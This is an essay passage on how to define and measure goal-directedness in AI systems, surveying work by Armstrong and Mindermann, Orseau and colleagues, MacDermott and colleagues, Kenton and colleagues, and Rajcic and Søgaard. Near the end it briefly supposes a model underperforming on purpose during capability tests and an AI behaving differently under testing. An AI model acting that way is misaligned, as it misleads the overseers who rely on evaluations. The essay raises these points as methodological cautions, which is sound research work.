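The first explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and likes what they drink. The second is that they are perfectly irrational and dislike it. The third is that they have no preference.

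Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that a helper who knows nothing about the person's reward function has no safe option, because whatever the helper does, under some reward function the outcome falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

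Reversing the signs works for imperfect planners too. Someone who wants to be healthy but often skips their morning run behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and makes the opposite mistakes. If p is the planner and R the reward function, define −p as the planner that reverses every reward and then plans as p does. Given −R, this planner reverses the rewards back to R and produces the same policy:

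(−p)(−R) = p(R).

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Choosing the simplest explanation seems natural. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

With a few extra instructions to run the planner on the reward function, any such program can also produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. If the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200 in total, each of the three takes at most 10,200 bits. The three are therefore always among the simplest explanations.

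The explanation we would believe is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. An explanation of their behaviour would have to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a bias, which people judge differently in different cultures and sometimes from one moment to the next. The claim that the believable explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human judgement and with the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality.

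The problem of reversed signs does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing a planner and a reward function takes only a few instructions, so R and −R give explanations of nearly the same length.

Even a small difference in length between two explanations may matter. Someone who prefers short programs usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the choice of programming language can easily change the lengths by more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in a suitable language the single character "0" could stand for the correct explanation. So if a small difference in length decides between R and −R, the choice of language has probably determined the result.

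Other measures of simplicity don't solve this problem either. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but an explanation that used the first in half of the situations and the third in the rest could still meet the requirement.

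### Which assumptions would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

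A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the explanation with reversed signs, but it is too strong, because many human mistakes are systematic. An observer who makes this assumption will conclude that someone who always puts off going to the dentist doesn't want healthy teeth.

Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These goals are opposites in this round, but both lead her to call.

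The two versions of Alice use different procedures. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. An observer who could read the procedure could tell which goal she had, but only by assuming that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

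The maintained-state definition avoids this uncertainty by assuming a planner under which a system always produces the state it has as its goal. This rules out a thermostat that has the goal of avoiding 20 °C but always does the opposite of what would achieve it. The assumption is sensible for thermostats that work, but anyone who says that a thermostat with a slipped sensor is failing has to assume a different planner.

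### Allowing only goals about states

Function A rewards whole histories, so one response is to allow only goals about states. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tests this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If goals can be about histories, the traveller may like round trips. If goals can be only about which city the traveller is in, no goal explains all three payments. San Jose would have to be worth at least $50 more than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley, which would make San Francisco worth at least $150 more than itself.

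Alex Turner proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that when rewards depend only on states, some sets of policies cannot be the complete set of optimal policies for any reward function. John Wentworth and David Lorell use a stricter restriction in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, where only the state at a final time has value.

Suppose a robot can enter a yard by the north or the south gate, and can drive to shed A or shed B from either gate. It always drives to A from the north gate and to B from the south gate. If only its final location matters, the first choice is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, and the second only if B is at least as good as A. The sheds must therefore be equally good, which makes either shed an optimal choice from either gate. No utility function over the sheds makes this policy the only optimal one. An observer could still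 say that the robot doesn't care where it ends up, so restricting goals to final locations doesn't rule out this behaviour unless we also exclude goals that value every outcome equally.

This is similar to requiring plasticity, which the robot would show if it drove to shed A from both gates.

However, the restriction fails if the robot remembers which gate it used, because "at A after entering from the north" and "at A after entering from the south" are then different states. A utility function can give 1 to being at A after entering from the north or at B after entering from the south, and 0 to the other two states. This makes the robot's policy the only optimal one. The sensor on the rock allowed the same construction.

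Ngo points out that in the real world the final state is never quite the same as the first. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, may have sunburn and remembers the trip. The theory does not require an agent to ignore such differences.

The restriction also excludes some ordinary goals. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not show whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested another example to him, of someone who wants to play a whole song. They would not be satisfied with playing the last note while wrongly believing that they had played the rest.

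Ngo concludes that people should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and use the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness instead. He later added that he was no longer confident that his definitions of coherence were useful, but he still stood by the general argument.

### Fixing the class of goals first

Another response is to decide in advance which goals are allowed. The observer can still choose among them after watching the system. Suppose each allowed goal is for a room's temperature to end every night in one particular one-degree band, out of 100 possible bands. If the temperature ended each night in a random band, the probability of it ending in the same band on all five of five nights would be (1/100)⁴, or one in 100 million. An observer who sees this happen has good evidence that something is keeping the temperature there.

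An observer who may choose any set of bands as the goal after seeing the results will always succeed, because they can choose the bands where the temperature ended up. Requiring a small target set doesn't prevent this, since those bands number at most five out of 100. Choosing the goal afterwards does little harm if there are few goals to choose from, but it makes the test worthless if every set of bands is allowed.

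Fixing the class leaves two problems. It doesn't exclude the marble, since being at the bottom of a bowl would belong to almost any reasonable class of goals about position. Somebody also has to choose the class, and a person determined to give the rock a goal could include "20 cm for each joule" from the start. Only a judgement about which features matter would exclude that goal. Ngo thinks any useful version of coherence has to group outcomes by the features humans consider important. The verdict then depends partly on human interests, but once someone has fixed the class, the system's behaviour determines whether it passes.

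### Whether trivial targets matter

In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail discusses the trivial target, which someone creates by taking the exact outcome of a system's behaviour as what the system was optimizing for. The group doesn't think such targets seriously threaten definitions of optimization, but it says a good definition has to clarify the matter.

Every system has some goal unless the definition limits which goals count, but it is still informative to learn that a system has a particular goal. Similarly, anyone can draw some curve through ten points on a graph, but it is informative to learn that the points lie on a straight line. Someone can find a target set for any room, but learning that one room returns to 20 °C after people open the windows is informative because another room might not.

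The comparison with curves does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A curve that bends to pass through every point is more complicated than a straight line, but −R is almost exactly as simple as R and, with its reversed planner, fits the same complete policy. Suppose a student could pass an exam but keeps failing it. Anyone who says the student wants to pass has to assume something about how the student's wishes lead to actions, and cannot test that assumption by watching the student fail again.

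## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism

A teacher cannot prove from behaviour alone that a student wants to pass an exam, but can check whether assuming so leads to good predictions. Someone who thinks the student wants to pass will expect them to change study methods or ask for help after a failure, while someone who knows only the student's habits will expect those habits to continue. Many researchers in agent foundations now compare explanations this way. They ask whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal, rather than which state the system maintains.

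### The intentional stance

The comparison comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways to predict what something will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) puts two of them into mathematical form. In the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is built. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals, and expect it to act on them. Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

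This test responds to the argument that you can find a goal for any behaviour. A utility function that rewards a robot for each of its twitches fits its behaviour perfectly, but predicts the next twitch no better than a list of twitches does.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. A thrown stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain why it follows that curve rather than another, which the goal of reaching the ground does not. A marble in a bowl is similar. The goal of lying at the bottom predicts where the marble ends up, but not that a marble released from the side first rolls past the bottom and part of the way up the other side, several times. Mechanics predicts every swing as well as the resting place. The goal predicts equally well only for an observer who ignores the swings and records where the marble is a minute later.

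Dennett thought a thermostat was the simplest artefact to which people could usefully apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because the mechanism "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

They update Dennett's example of a game-playing computer to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It includes a neural network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. But someone who knows only that the network wants to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, but can't predict any of its moves. To do that, they would also have to work out which moves are good.

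Researchers in agent foundations usually expect more of a goal-directed system than behaviour that a goal predicts well. They want to restrict which goals count, and they expect the system to adapt when its surroundings change and a more goal-directed system to reach its goal more efficiently. Those who write about risks from AI often add that the system should take distant consequences into account, which a thermostat does not. Formal versions of Dennett's account try to specify which goals are allowed and how to measure whether one explanation predicts better than another, neither of which his informal account specifies.

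### A walker and a lamp

Orseau and colleagues give an observer two families of explanations. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a system that tries, with some errors, to maximise a utility function. The observer starts with even odds between the two families and updates them with Bayes' rule. After each new piece of behaviour, the observer multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by the probability that the agent family assigned to that behaviour, divided by the probability that the device family assigned to it.

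Suppose a walker on a grid can step north, south, east or west, and a lamp stands due north of it. The walker may be an agent heading for the lamp or a device that always goes north. To allow for errors, suppose that under each explanation the walker takes the predicted step with probability 9/10 and each of the other three with probability 1/30. Five steps north then have the same probability under both explanations, 0.9⁵ or about 0.59, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1.

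Now someone moves the lamp to a spot due east of the walker. A step east has a probability of 9/10 under the agent explanation and 1/30 under the device explanation, so if the walker takes one, the odds become 27 to 1 in favour of the agent. After five steps east they are 27⁵, or about 14 million, to 1. If the walker instead takes another step north, the odds become 27 to 1 in favour of the device. As in Powers's test, the observer learns nothing until a disturbance makes the two explanations predict different behaviour.

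But "always go north" is a weak alternative to the goal. A machine with light sensors that steps towards the brightest side would also turn east. It predicts the walker's steps as well as the goal does, so observing more steps would not change the odds between them. The odds then depend on the probability the observer gave each explanation at the start.

Orseau and colleagues consider halving an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. This limits the odds in favour of an agent explanation over a device explanation. A program that works out the best way to reach any goal is itself a device, so adding it to an agent explanation produces a device explanation. If the program took 20 bits, the odds in favour of agents could never exceed 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. A longer program would raise the limit.

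The observer can weaken this limit by also penalising programs that take a long time to run, because planning is slow. Orseau and colleagues point out that the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's utility function twice. This correction is reasonable, but for something like a thermostat, where the two descriptions are about equally simple, its size could easily decide the result. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

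### Paths among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths they drew through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. A device's rule determined each step from the device's last step and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different rules.

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
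|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Takes 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These results mostly match what people would say, but the odds do not measure how well a system pursues its goal. The roundabout path gives stronger evidence of an agent than the direct path does, because that balloon was hard to reach and the path was longer.

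The random path also shows that the better of the two explanations can still be poor. Giving every direction a probability of one quarter at each step would have predicted that path better than either the device or the agent explanation did.

In another test, the walker set off towards one balloon but turned towards a different one before arriving. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents that keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of the device explanation. When they allowed agents that sometimes change goals, the odds were hundreds of trillions to 1 in favour of the agent explanation. The second kind of agent predicted the same path far better, so an observer who had considered both kinds could easily have chosen between them. An observer who had considered only the first kind would have wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the walker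 was a device.

### Comparing a goal with chance

Listing every mechanism that might explain a system's behaviour is hard. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a mechanism's predictions.

The observer first chooses which of the system's variables to treat as decisions, and a utility function over outcomes that the decisions might affect. For each possible average utility, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents of every skill level, and choosing the most random ones avoids assuming anything else about the agents. Finally, the observer takes the policy that best predicts the system's decisions. The score is how much better this policy predicts them than a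 guess that gives every option the same probability.

In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The model policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.9. If we measure prediction by the average logarithm, to base 2, of the probability given to what the mouse does, then

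score = 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten choices by the 90% mouse would provide 5.3 bits on average, or odds of about 40 to 1.

A mouse that turns right 90% of the time, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. It moves towards the cheese only half the time, so the best model policy for that goal is random guessing. But the same mouse scores 0.53 bits for the goal of being on the right. A walker that always goes north would get the highest possible score for the goal of being further north.

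MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions. They avoid this trivial result by excluding the system's actions from the outcomes that the utility function can reward. We would therefore learn little from scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes.

The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits for a utility function that rewards getting cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem with reversed signs, which means a thermostat scores as high for avoiding 20 °C as for keeping to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result because they are measuring how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can give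 a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance.

Marbles and thermostats both do very well on this measure. The observer chooses which variables count as decisions, so they can treat a marble's direction of movement as a decision between left and right, even if a marble doesn't really decide anything. In a bowl of thick syrup, the marble always moves towards the bottom, so it gets the full bit for each decision. A thermostat that always heats the room below 20 °C and never above it gets the full bit too.

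### Nearer and more distant goals

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one.

The kidneys' goal might be a steady water content in the blood or the animal's survival. If the kidneys affect survival only through the water content, their score for controlling the water content cannot be lower than their score for survival. The scores therefore cannot show that survival is the real goal and water content only a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this. A system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without looking far into the future.

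### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure for policies in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and its task is to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square up 30% of the time. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

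In one experiment, the agent moved at random for a fixed share of the time and otherwise made the best move. It scored 2.4 for the reward it was pursuing with 10% random moves, 0.2 with 50%, and almost nothing with 90%. MacDermott and colleagues also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score. Those scores also fell as the share of random moves rose, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09.

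The agent that makes 10% of its moves at random has a surprisingly low score of 2.4. The model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent's random moves are as likely to take it onto the cliff as to be wasted. Its low score therefore probably reflects the kind of mistakes it makes as well as their number.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. They scored the best policy for each version.

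| Size of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Highest score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, many policies achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it, which is why the score for the actual reward mostly falls. The search found higher scores for the larger regions because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the rest, so it behaves as if only those squares were its goal.

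This matters when using the measure to find out what a system's goal is. With four goal squares, the highest-scoring utility function describes a narrower goal than the one the policy is optimal for. The search can also miss the highest-scoring function. With one goal square, it found a score of 34.3, although the actual reward scores 37.8.

### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug, but it does not meet this definition because, as the paper points out, it would not change if the pipe were wider. An observer who looked only at how well the rock stops the water might wrongly conclude that stopping it is the rock's goal.

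In their example, a mouse is on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Choosing left now gets the cheese with a probability of 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the new ice should switch to choosing left, but a clockwork mouse that always chooses right won't switch. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse cares about by moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse's choices change.

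This test excludes both the marble and the thermostat. The marble responds to forces in the same way even when rolling no longer brings it back to the same place. The thermostat keeps the heater on longer when someone opens a window, but its rule stays the same. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder.

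Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. They likewise classify the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but usually not a trained system whose policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Platelets would similarly pass only together with natural selection.

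But some simple systems adapt without help. If someone reversed the heater in the room with the random switch, the temperature would leave its permitted range and the switch would keep picking settings until it found one that worked with the reversed heater. This room, like Ashby's homeostat, passes the informal version of the test without help from its designer. The test also suggests that the room's goal is to keep the temperature within that range. The formal version assumes that agents always choose the best policy for their situation, which fits a random switch less well.

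Kenton and colleagues make two objections to how Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, describing its goal cannot be shorter than describing its behaviour directly. Second, an observer who bases the comparison on what a system actually does may mistake an accident, such as the rock in the pipe, for an agent. The second objection would not apply if the observer could move the lamp or widen the pipe.

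Their own test requires the investigator to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. They describe essentially the same mouse with and without such variables, and show that the test finds an agent in only one of the descriptions. They also acknowledge that the test has an advantage over their own measure, which depends on the situations the system usually meets. Under their measure, two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores because they lead to different places.

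### A goal and beliefs to go with it

A cat crouching at a mousehole is behaving sensibly if it wants a mouse and believes mice come out of holes, or equally if it wants cream and believes cream comes out of holes. To rule out the desire for cream, an observer has to assume something about the cat's beliefs.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute goals and beliefs together. They suppose a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, or at least the probability of each response. The theorist then imagines an environment for the system to believe it is in, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other way of responding to inputs would make the event more likely to happen at least once in that environment. The imagined environment does not have to resemble the real one.

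McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if the goal is an event that will happen whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. A stricter condition is that the system's policy must be the only best one under the attribution. They prove that only deterministic systems meet this condition, and that all of them do. A system that chooses at random among several actions generally can't do better than the best of those actions, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. The exception is that a system with limited memory can sometimes do better by acting at random.

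A marble, a thermostat and a rock all meet the demanding condition if they behave deterministically. This is consistent with the aim of McGregor and colleagues, who set aside whether a thermostat is really an agent and want a theory of the sense in which it behaves as if it were one. But their theorem shows that optimality alone cannot separate goal-directed systems from others, even when the theorist knows everything about how a system would behave.

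They also found that the beliefs attributed to a system have to change in an unusual way as it acts. Suppose a robot has to destroy a wasps' nest, which has a 60% chance of being in the left shed and a 40% chance of being in the right. It can spray one shed at a time but cannot tell whether it has hit the nest. Its best plan is to spray the left shed and then the right. Spraying the left shed gives the robot no new information, so by ordinary reasoning there is still a 60% chance that the nest was in the left shed. Someone who attributed that belief to the robot would expect it to spray the left shed again.

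To make sense of the robot's next move, the theorist has to update the robot's attributed beliefs as if the first spray had failed, so that it now believes the nest is in the right shed. McGregor and colleagues prove that updating in this way always gives a permissible attribution, unless the system has limits such as a small memory. The attributed beliefs therefore depend partly on the goal, so the theorist cannot use behaviour to settle the beliefs first and the goal afterwards.

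### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its objections concern changes to the mouse-and-cheese example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore gives every behaviour a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. But 0 is a sensible way to record that there is no evidence, so this objection is weak. A stronger objection is that the mouse may really be searching for cheese that is not there, like Scheffler's cat at the empty hole. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score does not show that a system has no goal. An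 observer could put the mouse in other grids that do contain cheese, but the result would then depend on which grids the observer chooses.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is as good as any available to it. They concede that the measure may already deal with this case, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

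In the final example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the observer records only that the mouse ends up in the black hole, its choices make no difference and it scores 0. If the observer records "swallowed after going left" and "swallowed after going right" as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left scores the full bit. The score depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to distinguish, and the mouse's behaviour does not determine that choice.

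### How specific is the goal?

The same difficulty arises with real cheese. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a goal with certain conditions from a goal with those conditions and one more. For example, a tennis player who wins a match may have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin.

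Experiments can answer some of these questions. If an experimenter replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse eats the bread, cheese was not essential. As in Powers's experiments with cursors, the experimenter can rule out only goals they have thought of and can separate. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this process has no natural end. But that does not mean that nobody can discover a system's goal, just as disagreement about exactly where a mountain stops does not mean that nobody can discover where the mountain is.

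Goals are also harder to identify in practice when agents compete. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so an observer has to work out what each expects of the other. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that deal with people and with one another. There may still be a goal to measure, just as a chess position has a best move even though it is usually too hard to compute.

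Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their description of the measures seems correct. But as with Samengo's boundaries, the observer's choice of variables and rival explanations does not affect whether the walker turns east when the lamp moves.

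They recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to identify their goals. For instance, investigators could look for persistence without assuming that a system has intentions. This would help them find dangerous behaviour, but persistence is one of Nagel's two criteria, and a marble in a simulated bowl would also meet it.

### Willingness and capability

The scores so far combine how hard a system tries with how much it is able to do. A stone and an exhausted mouse that both stay where they are may score the same, although the mouse would go to the cheese if it could. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that tries to separate effort from ability in language models. The researchers first estimate a model's capabilities in controlled settings. They then work out how well it would do on a larger task if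 it fully used those capabilities, and compare this with how well it actually does.

Suppose a task has two independent parts, and a model succeeds at each part 80% of the time when asked for that part alone. If it used its abilities fully, it would complete the whole task 64% of the time. If it completes the task only 32% of the time, it is succeeding half as often as it could. A weaker model that succeeds at each part 60% of the time and completes the whole task 36% of the time is using its abilities fully. The weaker model therefore seems more willing to do the task, although the two get similar results.

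Rajcic and Søgaard think that this could, in theory, deal with the stone and the black hole, because even the best possible behaviour would achieve very little in either case. But the researchers choose the task, so the method measures how far a model pursues that task, not what else it might be pursuing. A model that held back to do something else would look the same as a careless one. The method also relies on the model doing its best when the researchers measure its capabilities. If the model holds back then too, they will underestimate what it can do and overestimate its willingness to pursue the task.

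### Behaviour or internal structure

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether a system's goal is a property of its behaviour. Some hold that two systems that would behave alike in every situation must be equally goal-directed. Looking inside a system may help predict what it will do next, but on this view its internal workings are not part of what it means to have a goal.

Others define goal-directedness partly by what happens inside the system. Richard Ngo's list, which Kenton and colleagues cite, includes self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, and adapting plans flexibly. Neither a marble nor a thermostat has any of these features. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a much stronger sense of goal-directedness than they need.

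Those who favour internal structure argue that systems with different insides hardly ever behave identically. A lookup table could in principle match a system that plans by listing the same response for every situation, but with 300 yes-or-no inputs it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Very simple systems are an exception, such as the two heaters that behave identically but have different reference values.

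AlphaGo is a more realistic case. The full program searches through many possible continuations of the game, but its network can also choose moves without any search. An observer might not be able to tell from a few games which of them was playing. Knowing whether the player searches would still help to predict how it would handle an unusual position. Someone who defines goals by behaviour can reply that the difference would then appear in behaviour. The two sides therefore agree about the evidence more than they seem to, provided that "behaviour" includes what a system would do in unobserved situations. In practice, researchers have only a limited sample of behaviour, which could be very misleading if an AI system behaved differently during testing.

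MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a neural network's internal workings could reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, perhaps more reliably than behavioural tests when its surroundings change. In 2024 they thought such methods were still too undeveloped and behavioural tests were more practical. They also hoped to combine the two by scoring a network against utility functions that take its internal states as input.

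Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

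This experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the programs could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The weights did contain that information, since they completely determine what the network does, and anyone could identify the task by running the network on some points from both tasks. Sorting points is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, because the network's outputs do not affect what happens to it next.

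Rajcic and Søgaard cite an experiment that gives another reason to be careful about what to look for. Cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the mice had progressed through a task, whatever the goal was, and a search for a stored image of the goal might have missed those cells. They also imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. An investigator who could read everything in its brain would find a search for yellow things, but would still have to look at the mouse's surroundings to connect that search with cheese.
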